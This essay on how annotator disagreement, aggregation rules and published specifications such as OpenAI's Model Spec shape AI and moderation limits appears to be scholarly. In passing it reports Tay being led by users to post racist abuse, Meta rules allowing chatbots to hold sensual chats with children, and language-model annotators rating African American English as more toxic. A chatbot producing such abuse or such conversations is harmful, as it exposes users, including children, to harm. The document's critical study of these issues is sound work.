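Without a definition of "harmful", one annotator may worry about the insecticide and another about leaving the nest there for a week. Both labels are acceptable, and a developer who trains on them can't tell which danger the annotators had in mind.

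Kirk and colleagues don't rank the four combinations. They advise developers to consider how well they can define their aim, foresee the model's uses and judge what the task requires. A broad question can bring out qualities that nobody thought to list, but the answers don't show why annotators preferred one text to another. Annotators may also take shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer text. Asking about specific dimensions avoids these problems but can draw attention away from others that matter just as much.

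They do insist that developers state which combination they are using, because some have contradicted themselves. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, wrote that judging a summary is subjective, but on the same page discussed disagreement between annotators as "noise" that one might hope to average out. If the judgements are subjective, averaging them removes people's opinions along with their mistakes.

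A descriptive task also has limits, set by the annotators' own views. Kirk and colleagues criticise Bai and colleagues' dataset for making no provision for annotators' identity, even though its design relies on their personal judgement. They describe the annotators of such datasets as a few crowd workers based in the United States. Someone in Nairobi who objects to the standard of "harmless" used to train a chatbot on this data has no definition to dispute and can't find out whose opinions the standard reflects.

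### Agreement at the extremes

Kirk and colleagues expect people to disagree about alignment mainly at the margins. They compare this to human rights declarations, which have wide support for a right to life but are vague about contested applications such as abortion. Annotators will probably assume that a chatbot shouldn't try to harm life or property, even without a guideline against it, so in such cases it hardly matters whether the task is prescriptive or descriptive.

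They add that developers may still need to limit the range of acceptable interpretations, and cite as a warning Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users induced it to post racist abuse. Most people would have rejected those posts, but Tay's behaviour depended on whoever chose to talk to it, and some of those people wanted it to be abusive. Wide agreement that something is unacceptable therefore protects a system only if the people who supply the data share that view, or if someone writes the limit down.

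Kirk and colleagues regard the choice of annotators as a partial solution. A carefully recruited group would have prevented much of what went wrong with Tay. It would help less in deciding whether a chatbot should explain why some fertilisers explode, since a chemistry student and a bomb-maker might ask for the explanation in the same words. A balanced group would probably disagree, and the developer would still have to decide whether to accept both labels.

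### How often people prefer the same answer

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured disagreement on data of this kind, using 720 items from Bai and colleagues' dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item was a conversation with two possible answers. Two of the 33 annotators, all on a graduate computer science course, judged each item. The annotators had an hour of training but no definition of a good answer, because the researchers wanted to leave room for personal interpretation.

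Everyone worked in two formats at different times. In one, they scored the "quality" of each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together, chose the better one or neither, and said whether their choice was a little or much better. To compare the formats, the researchers worked out which answer each person's separate scores favoured.

| Two annotators' preferences | From separate scores | From direct comparison |
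|---|---|---|
| Same | 54% | 59% |
| Only one had a preference | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In this experiment, the coefficients for comparisons and scores were almost the same, although researchers have often assumed that comparisons are more reliable. Comparisons produced slightly more identical answers but also more direct conflicts. How a developer treats "neither" has a larger effect on agreement. Annotators agreed on 81% of the direct comparisons if "neither" counts as compatible with any preference, and on 59% if it doesn't.

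The researchers then removed the items with the largest disagreements, which raised weighted kappa for the comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale that also accounts for how much better the chosen answer was. They describe the remaining data as high quality. But kappa was bound to rise, because they had deleted the disagreements that their quadratic weights penalise most. They removed a comparison only if the two people chose opposite answers and at least one considered their choice much better. These comparisons made up 13% of the data and may have included the clearest conflicts of values. A developer who trains on the filtered data has set a limit that allows mild conflicts but excludes strong ones.

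Changing the format also changed which items people disagreed about. Only about a quarter of the items that counted as ambiguous in one format were ambiguous in the other, and the sizes of the disagreements in the two formats were barely correlated (0.2). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves. That may be too strong, because with only two annotators per item, one careless answer could make an easy item look ambiguous. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat "contested" as a fixed property of an item.

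Individual annotators were not very consistent between formats either. A person's scores and direct comparison favoured the same answer 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people agreed when making direct comparisons. Some of this is probably the ordinary inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found when people repeated a task after two weeks. But comparing two answers may also draw attention to different qualities than scoring each one separately. A polite but evasive answer might score a 4 on its own but lose to a blunt one that answers the question. If so, the developer's choice of format influences what counts as good.

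According to the analysis mentioned earlier, pure error explains only a minority of the disagreements in preference data. Developers who want annotators to agree therefore have to specify what makes one answer better than another, and several companies now publish their specifications.

### What a published rulebook fixes

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it is organised around five values: serving what people really intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. Microsoft published its own rulebook the month before.

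Few people would disagree with the five values, but they often conflict, as Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. On their own, they would leave almost as much open to interpretation as the word "alignment" does. The limits come mainly from the more detailed rules and from a ranking that determines which rule or instruction takes priority in a conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the ranking has had five levels since September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Mowshowitz found it essentially unchanged in the new version.

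The levels described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) include hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, and defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else.

| Kind of rule | Can users change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule (root or system level) | no | not helping to make a bomb |
| User-level default | yes, with an explicit instruction | being truthful and objective |
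| Guideline-level default | yes, even without asking directly | tone and style |

Here, a hard rule removes some answers from the acceptable range for everyone, while a default sets a starting point inside the range. If a user asks the chatbot to mock them, it should generally do so, even though a low-level rule discourages abuse. The same insults are therefore acceptable for a user who asked for them and an error for one who didn't. An annotator can't label them correctly without seeing the request.

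Hard rules still need interpretation. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws when it explains the purpose of root-level rules. Laws differ between countries, as the Dutch and Belgian rules on hate speech do, so one absolute rule can produce different limits in Amsterdam and Brussels. OpenAI also moves rules between levels. In October 2026, the rule that a model must control the side effects of its actions went from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz adds that users may already have been able to do much the same in practice. Labels made under the old version would still need checking, and OpenAI has announced at least five updates since September 2025.

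In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that the model, now called GPT, can point out that the user might regret sending the angry email. But GPT must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as if the user had already decided. It could warn the user and then write the email, but presumably could not quietly write a milder one. OpenAI has thus chosen a position between what people ask for and what they might prefer on reflection, which the word "alignment" alone does not settle. Because GPT should raise the possible regret only "when appropriate", two annotators could disagree about whether a warning is considerate or patronising and both cite the text.

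OpenAI argues that written rules will remain necessary even if models become much more intelligent. A capable model can solve a mathematical problem, but intelligence doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. The argument applies equally to crowd workers who interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they see fit. It is a good argument for publishing the rules, though it doesn't show that a company should write them.

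At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and a group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI reports that "real consensus is often possible" once people write down a trade-off precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. This matches the experience of annotation teams that resolve their differences by discussion. OpenAI's report is weaker evidence about the public, since its employees have more reason to agree with each other than its users around the world do.

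Guidelines can also rely less on explicit rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue, and thinks that the October revision widened the gap. An annotator who finds a broken rule can point to it, but judging whether a reply lacks good character means weighing the whole reply against an ideal, so two careful people may differ more often. But an ideal of character still gives some guidance in situations no rule anticipated. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it doesn't expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

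### Whether a rulebook settles hard cases

In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios that covers as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples of each. OpenAI reports that its models' compliance has improved considerably over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules that they had no chance to learn. It also acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the Spec. A written target lets users tell whether a strange reply is a fault or a deliberate choice.

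A high compliance score shows that a model does what the assessors think the Spec requires, even if the Spec supports other readings. Researchers could test for this by having several assessors separately apply the Spec to the same difficult replies, then comparing the verdicts. Frequent disagreement would reveal passages that support more than one reading. OpenAI knows that such passages exist, because it lists ambiguities where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among its reasons for revising the Spec.

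The assessors in such a test would often be models, and agreement between models is weak evidence that a text is clear. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models judging the same answers tended to agree with each other more than people did. They suspect that bias and a lack of diversity are the cause. The models' choices of the better answer correlated moderately with people's, but the two groups agreed little about how much better it was. Several judge models could therefore agree on one reading of "appropriate" while human readers still disagreed. Developers would also have to validate each judge, with all the problems that forced-choice ratings cause.

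Examples can reduce ambiguity if they lie close to a limit. OpenAI says that it selects examples for this reason and usually shows one acceptable reply and one violation. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply provides the plan, and the violation first requires the user to consider whether such a company is ethical. These replies are far apart, and annotators could reasonably disagree about one that falls between them, such as a complete plan that ends with one sentence about deaths from smoking. Mowshowitz similarly criticises many examples added in October 2026 because their answers are so obvious, for several reasons at once, that neither a model nor a reader learns how to handle difficult cases.

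OpenAI also asks the public where the limits should lie. In 2025 it ran an exercise called Collective Alignment, which it credits in its release notes with several improvements to the September version. The notes do not list these improvements individually or connect them to particular objections. With the latest version, OpenAI again invited people to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck. An open invitation mainly attracts people who already know about the Spec and have strong opinions about it. Like the internet users who voted on pairs of answers in Zheng and colleagues' project, they may differ a lot from everyone else who uses the product. The public can influence the limits, but OpenAI decides which suggestions to adopt.

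### Personalising within limits

If people want different answers, a developer can try to give each of them the answer they want. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that infers what kind of user someone is from their choices and adjusts the reward model accordingly. It outperformed existing methods by 10% to 25%. In the earlier example, this approach could satisfy both the 60 people who want brief answers and the 40 who want detail. Kirk and colleagues note that personalisation requires descriptive data, because annotators who all apply one definition leave no record of how their preferences differ.

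Few developers would let personal preferences decide everything, so they combine personalisation with fixed limits. If *H*(*x*) is the set of answers to request *x* that the hard rules allow, and *P*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) is the set that user *u* would accept, the acceptable range for that user is

*A*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) = *H*(*x*) ∩ *P*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*)

Two users' ranges can both lie within *H*(*x*) and have no answer in common. If a user will accept only answers that the hard rules forbid, that user's range is empty and the model has to refuse. OpenAI's combination of hard rules and changeable defaults broadly works this way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever remains.

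Fleisig and colleagues reply that personalisation changes the normative question without removing it. The developer no longer has to choose one answer for everyone, but must decide when the system may adapt to a user. They consider it beneficial to explain a scientific idea differently to students at different levels, but harmful to support misinformation because a user already believes it. Both can give users what they want, so preferences alone can't show where to draw the line. In the formula, the question shifts from *P*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) to *H*(*x*), and somebody still has to decide what *H*(*x*) contains.

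OpenAI makes truthfulness a user-level default, so the model should not drift towards a user's mistaken beliefs merely because it has detected them. A user who wants a different factual stance has to request it explicitly, which protects people from being misled without knowing it. This does less to address Fleisig and colleagues' worry, because a person can openly request a one-sided article about vaccines and then send it to relatives who don't know how it was produced. *P*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*) does not include the relatives' preferences, so only a limit that applies to everyone can protect them.

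Some conflicts can be resolved with an answer that satisfies both sides, without personalising answers or picking a winner. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of two annotators who disagree about a pair of answers because one wants an answer that doesn't discriminate and the other wants a concise one. A third answer could be both. Annotators making comparisons can only choose between the answers in front of them, but asking for their reasons might reveal this possibility. The approach fails when the preferences are incompatible, for instance when one person wants a chatbot to take sides on abortion and another wants it never to do so.

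Personalisation can also make a limit harder to notice. The October version of the Spec adds a section on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Users can change guideline-level defaults without asking directly, so a model may infer from someone's past messages that they prefer gentle criticism and soften its feedback on their next piece of writing. Unless the model says so, the writer has no particular reason to suspect that someone else would have got harsher feedback on the same text.

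## How unstated limits decide outcomes and escape challenge

Personalisation can hide a limit that somebody chose. Routine steps in building a classifier can also create a limit without anyone choosing it. For example, a forum might want to delete hateful posts automatically. Its staff ask annotators "Is this post hateful?", drop those who seem unreliable, and label a post hateful if at least half of the rest say yes. They then train a classifier on these labels and use it to delete posts, even though nobody has defined "hateful".

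### How a limit forms without a rule

The limit begins with how annotators read the question. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct these readings from the labels alone. They used DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Each of 123 annotators had judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. The researchers had a language model record what each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject, and looked for simple rules that predicted each annotator's labels. They then compared these rules with rules that predicted safety experts' labels.

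The task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some annotators judged the whole conversation and mistakenly marked a harmless reply as unsafe because of what the user had written. Others marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, or because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't clearly cover either case. The experts' labels serve as the gold standard, so their decision to label such replies safe settled the question, although Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators who objected to changing the subject had a point. The reconstructed rules are only approximate. When the researchers tested the method on language models acting as annotators, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of each model's labels in one dataset.

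Removing unreliable annotators can narrow the range of readings further. Many filters look for unusual labels, so they can flag a careful person with a minority view as well as a spammer who clicks through without reading. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other means. DICES-350 had 19 spammers among its 123 annotators, and the other dataset, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, had 40 among 207.

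On the survey, no filter sorted people more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, the best results came from removing only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators. The filters work best against people who answer at random, but most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If most posts are harmless, someone who always clicks "no" will agree with the majority more often than a careful dissenter. *NUTMEG* (2025) also shows in simulations that a standard model of annotator reliability could lead a researcher to mistake a systematic difference between groups for poor work.

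### Ten people and one post

Suppose ten annotators remain after filtering, and three of them belong to the group that a post targets. All three call the post hateful, and so does one of the other seven. That makes 40%, so with a 50% cut-off the post is labelled not hateful. If the forum had recruited five people from each group, and each group had judged the post at the same rates, the expected share would be (5 + 5/7) / 10, or 57%, and the post would be labelled hateful under the same rules.

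If *g* is the proportion of annotators who belong to the targeted group, the expected share of "hateful" votes is

*s* = *g* + (1 − *g*) / 7

This reaches 50% when *g* is 5/12, or about 42%. In effect, the forum labels this post hateful if the targeted group supplies at least 42% of the annotators, a rule that probably no one would write into guidelines.

Recruiting a representative sample would not help a small group. If the group makes up 13% of the population and 13% of the annotators, the expected share is only 25%. An equal split isn't neutral either, because it gives each member of the smaller group more influence. That may be justified, for instance if they bear the harm or notice references that other people miss, but somebody has to argue for it.

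The filter could also have changed the result. If it had removed the three members of the targeted group for disagreeing with most of the others, only one of the remaining seven annotators would have called the post hateful. The share of annotator pairs that agreed would have risen from 47% to 71%, and the forum's staff might have concluded that the data had improved.

Chance matters too, because many projects use only three annotators per item. If the forum drew three people at random from a large pool in which 40% consider the post hateful, at least two would call it hateful 35% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues found a similar instability in BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot answers published without detailed guidelines. Pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers they labelled. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people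 relabelled the dataset.

### Whose labels win the vote

The ten-person example is invented, but majority vote also represents real annotators unequally. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) uses kappa to measure how closely each annotator's labels agreed with the majority's. In a dataset of emotion labels, kappa for "disgust" was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

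The second collection recorded annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. The labels concerned sentiment, so the gap for hate speech could be larger or smaller. The kappa values are also slightly inflated, because each text had only about four votes, including the annotator's own.

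Disagreement about hate speech often concerns where it begins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled "hate", "offensive" or "normal". Of the disagreements, 42.6% were between "hate" and "offensive", whereas an even spread over the three pairs of labels would put a third there. This is consistent with annotators having different thresholds for hate, though the figure alone doesn't show whether the outvoted annotators share a background. A model trained on majority labels was confident even when it got these borderline posts wrong, with an average confidence of 0.71. A model that learned each annotator's labels separately was less confident in its mistakes, at 0.50, but its accuracy on these posts did not recover, which is unsurprising because measuring accuracy on a disputed post assumes that one side was right.

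### What classifiers learn from the labels

The best-known evidence of unfair results concerns African American English, a dialect spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets and estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in this dialect. The higher the estimate, the more often annotators had called the tweet "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

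The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets that were not in its training data. "White-aligned English" is their term for the comparison group.

| Result | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier: non-offensive tweets it called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second classifier: non-abusive tweets it called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
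| First classifier: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second classifier: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect. That accuracy and that error rate can both be true only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of all the tweets in the dialect offensive. A classifier that flags almost everything in the dialect will match most of those labels. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the first classifier served speakers of the dialect especially well.

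One could object that the tweets in the dialect really were ruder. The first collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech database, and the dialect detector relied on individual words, including swear words. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, and admitted that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

Their experiment with annotators avoids the objection because separate groups of workers judged the same 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information answered 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. That rate fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the labels depended heavily on context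 that the original task left out.

Other datasets had the same problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. Annotators' own beliefs seem to contribute. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If such annotators are the majority, Black users get less protection from abuse and lose more of their posts.

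### What recent studies find

Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models on 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled it angry more often, by an average of 15 points, though this gap was statistically significant for only nine of them. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026. The consistent direction is still striking, because the models came from nine organisations on three continents.

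A cut-off can turn a difference in scores into a difference in treatment. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.30 in Standard American English and 0.54 in African American English. A forum that deletes everything above 0.5 would remove only the second version, while a cut-off of 0.6 would keep both. The policy looks neutral because the forum applies the same cut-off to everyone. Ghimire considers the human choice of cut-off more worrying than the biased score itself.

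Commercial moderation services let their customers choose the cut-off. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them in 2024 with about five million queries (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). All five tended to miss hate speech that contained no slurs or names of groups, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged harmless posts that used reclaimed slurs or argued against hate speech. In one test, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were hateful. Many of the test texts were machine-written, so the services could perform differently on ordinary posts.

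Their results for Perspective show how much a cut-off can matter. On the full version of the same test data, Perspective scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. Yet at the cut-off used in the test, it missed 75% of the hateful texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower cut-off would have caught more hate speech with the same scores.

### How test scores hide the dispute

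Developers usually test a classifier against the same kind of majority labels they trained it on, so it can score very well even when many annotators disagree with the majority. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, examined this with 1.8 million comments Jigsaw collected for one of its competitions. The usual score, ROC AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and the best published model scored 0.95.

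The researchers wanted to know how many annotators would agree with each of a classifier's decisions. Some labels are slips, so they first estimated how often people depart from their own usual answer, using about 100,000 labels from people who had judged a comment more than once. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, for example, the researchers estimate that 54% of the labels are settled judgements of "toxic" and 28% of "not toxic", and they discard the remaining 18%.

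They then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. It would score a perfect 1 on the usual test, but only 0.73 against the annotators' settled judgements. A real model they trained fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The imaginary classifier would have a recall of only 0.49, because about half of the settled "toxic" judgements concerned comments that the majority had not found toxic. A platform that followed the majority vote perfectly would leave those comments online.

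Scores fell much less on tasks where people disagreed less about the answer. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would match 99.7% of settled judgements about which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% about what an image shows, but only 62.6% about whether an article is credible. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would accept either answer, in which case the corrected scores understate how well classifiers would satisfy users. The scores also don't depend on who disagrees, so they show how much disagreement majority vote hides but not whether the dissenters belong mainly to one group.

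### Why nobody can challenge the limit

Suppose the forum deletes a post and its writer appeals. If the forum had a written definition of hate speech, the writer could argue that the post doesn't meet it. Without one, the writer can only insist that the post isn't hateful, and the forum can reply that its classifier usually agrees with most annotators. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) describe the boundaries that aggregation produces as "hard to pinpoint, let alone contest".

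It's also unclear who should answer the complaint, because everyone involved can truthfully say they did not decide what counts as hateful. The annotators judged individual posts and never voted on a general limit. The person who chose majority vote followed a convention, and if the forum bought its classifier, the supplier provided only a score. Forum staff picked the cut-off, but they may not know what the score measures. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, some services did not clearly define their categories, and four of the five did not disclose what type of model they used.

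A critic who wants to show that the labels are unfair needs to know who disagreed. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that dataset creators most often released only the final label for each item. Some released percentages, which show how many people disagreed but not whether the same people were outvoted each time. The forum's 40% could come from the entire targeted group and one other person, or from four people with nothing in common. Even with individual labels, a critic can't tell these cases apart unless the dataset also records relevant facts about the annotators, and recording those facts can put the annotators' privacy at risk.

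Labels that a filter has removed are even harder to recover. For their study of spam filters, Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had both the individual labels and the spammers' responses. Choosing which items to keep can also erase disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga list five earlier Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny. Only one preserves individual labels, and another includes only comments on which all three annotators agreed, so it contains no evidence that people disagree about sexism.

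When a dataset is reused, its limits carry over into projects whose staff had no part in setting them. HateXplain, for example, was one of four collections that Hartmann and colleagues used to test the commercial services. If its majority labels put the boundary between "hate" and "offensive" in the wrong place, a service that puts it elsewhere will seem to make mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this problem and ran a second experiment that didn't depend on the labels, changing only the name of the group in otherwise identical sentences. Correcting the original collection would not correct the classifiers and test results already based on it.

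Language models used as annotators can spread a limit in the same way. Researchers often check such a model by comparing its labels with a small set of human labels. Törnberg warns that this check is unlikely to reveal the bias against African American English. If the human annotators share the bias, the model will even score better for having it.

### Two rules that became public

Companies sometimes have written limits but don't show them to the people affected. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, uncovered an example in its 2021 decision *Öcalan's isolation*. An Instagram user had called for a discussion of the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had designated Öcalan a dangerous individual. One moderator removed the post because they judged that it supported him, and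 a second moderator agreed.

After the Board took up the case, Facebook found internal guidance from 2017 that allowed people to discuss the prison conditions of designated individuals. Staff had failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018, so moderators had worked without it for about three years. The company restored the post but told the Board that it could not determine how many other posts it had wrongly removed. The two moderators had agreed with each other, so an agreement coefficient would not have revealed the missing exception. The user couldn't cite the exception because Facebook had not published it.

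The second case comes from *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, which Reuters published in August 2025, based on an internal document of more than 200 pages. The document defined which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its products. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Under these rules, a contractor who labelled such a reply unacceptable would have made an annotation error.

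Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and called them mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. A US senator announced an investigation the day after the article appeared. Parents and legislators could hardly have disputed this limit earlier, since they didn't know about it. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new limits the same way.

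### Whether written rules are any fairer

Meta's chatbot rules also support the objection that written limits can be just as unfair as unstated ones. According to Reuters, the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Their review did not prevent a result that Meta later disowned.

A bad written rule may do more harm than a vague question, because annotators apply it consistently. If the forum's guidelines classed every post with a slur as hateful, annotators would label reclaimed slurs hateful with high agreement. An annotator who understood how the community uses the word would have to apply the label anyway, whereas the vague question would allow them to dissent. Written rules can also be hard to change, since a change may mean retraining staff and relabelling old data.

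Clarifying a vague policy also means favouring some interpretations over others. Oesterling and colleagues discuss a principle asking for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any more precise version would have to favour somebody's understanding of those values. If the majority writes it, the text may only make its existing advantage official.

These are good reasons not to assume that a written rule is fair, but they don't show that vagueness protects anyone. In the ten-person example, the members of the targeted group were free to vote their own views and were outvoted. That freedom also ends once the forum trains its classifier, which can apply the majority's view to new posts as rigidly as any written rule.

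Unwritten limits can also last a long time. Sap and colleagues reported the bias against African American English in 2019, and Törnberg still found it in new models seven years later. Sap and colleagues needed two datasets, a dialect detector, two classifiers and an experiment with paid workers to demonstrate the bias. By contrast, Reuters journalists could quote a sentence from a Meta document, and Meta withdrew the passage within weeks.

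This comparison probably makes written rules look easier to change than they are. Removing a sentence is simpler than removing a bias from many organisations' models, but it doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will behave differently. Both Meta cases are known only because somebody exposed the rules, and unfair rules that remain secret can't appear in the evidence. Critics could dispute the chatbot rules because they could read them. Facebook's exception for prisoners had been in writing since 2017, but it didn't help an Instagram user who had never seen it.

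## Stating the limits and opening them to challenge

A forum that plans to delete hateful posts can decide whose view of "hateful" counts before it recruits any annotators. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of options from "democratic", where everyone's label has equal weight, to "expert-driven", where the designer asks only people who know the subject. They think it would be unreasonable to have people without medical training label medical data, but that all members of a community should have a say in its norms. They also count lived experience as expertise, so a forum could justify giving extra weight to labels from the people a slur targets.

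A designer who uses majority vote out of habit takes a position near the democratic end without choosing it. The result may not be democratic, because the annotators often don't resemble the people affected. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, for example, are disproportionately white and young.

The choice determines whom to recruit. A designer who wants to represent a population needs a representative sample of it, while one who wants expertise should send each item to people who know its subject. A middle option is to recruit extra people from groups that would otherwise have too few annotators. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend capping how many items one person labels, so that a dataset doesn't mainly reflect a few prolific annotators.

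They want annotators to know what the labels are for, including whether a system will use them to punish people. In a survey they cite, more than two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers thought knowing the purpose would help them with confusing tasks. This information can also move the limit. In the dress-code experiment, people found fewer violations than the facts implied, perhaps because a violation has consequences. A forum that tells annotators it will delete posts labelled "hateful" may therefore get fewer of those labels than one that doesn't tell them, and people who reuse the data need to know what the annotators were told.

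### Deciding which disagreement is relevant

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement while people build or test an AI system. The term covers weakening a view as well as removing it. For example, if nine annotators score a post 1 and one scores it 5, the average of 1.4 mostly hides the dissenting score. Recruitment can also weaken or remove views before labelling begins.

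Much depends on the word "relevant", since Fazelpour and Fleisher do not think every minority position deserves to survive. They give four reasons why disagreement can improve knowledge, and these help to identify the kind worth keeping:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge to a task. They also tend to share more of it, because they don't assume that everyone else already has it.
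- People who have worked together to understand and resist a form of oppression may recognise instances of it that others miss.
- People who expect to be contradicted look for evidence and give reasons, which adds to what the whole group knows.
- If well-informed people disagree about a label, everyone has reason to be less confident in it, and in any system trained on it.

These reasons also apply to tasks with correct answers. In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator notices that a chatbot's output threatens someone's privacy because she knows of other data that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about that data, so a majority vote would discard the only correct answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect evaluators' backgrounds to matter much less for routine tasks that need little skill.

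Fazelpour and Fleisher's reasons for respecting disagreement are less helpful when people know the same facts but hold different values. Two annotators may understand a comment about the hijab equally well and still disagree about whether it is sexist. Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately leave aside political and ethical reasons, which a designer would need to decide whether both labels are acceptable.

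They divide the work into three stages. The designer decides before the task whether disagreement could be useful and whom to include, during it how people work and communicate, and afterwards what to record and publish. A choice at one stage can undo a good choice at another. If a forum recruits people who recognise coded insults and then takes a majority vote, the vote may discard the labels they were recruited to provide.

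#### Belonging to a group and having a standpoint

A forum might try to include women's knowledge of sexism by recruiting more women. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that this may not work, because belonging to a group is different from having a standpoint. In the feminist theory they draw on, a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people acquire by examining and resisting oppression together. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to acquire one, but not all of them do, and outsiders can acquire one by joining that effort.

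In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, one woman in each group agreed with two men that certain advice about modesty was not sexist. On this account, each woman's agreement is weak evidence of what women with a relevant standpoint would say, even if she is typical of women her age. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, through whom people with a relevant standpoint are easier to find.

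The designer still has to choose the organisations. A women's rights group and a religious women's association may both have discussed the hijab for years and reached opposite conclusions. The designer needs a view about what counts as oppression before deciding which of them has the relevant standpoint. The distinction is a good reason not to treat demographic balance as proof of competence, but it isn't enough to determine which annotators to choose.

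#### Who does the work

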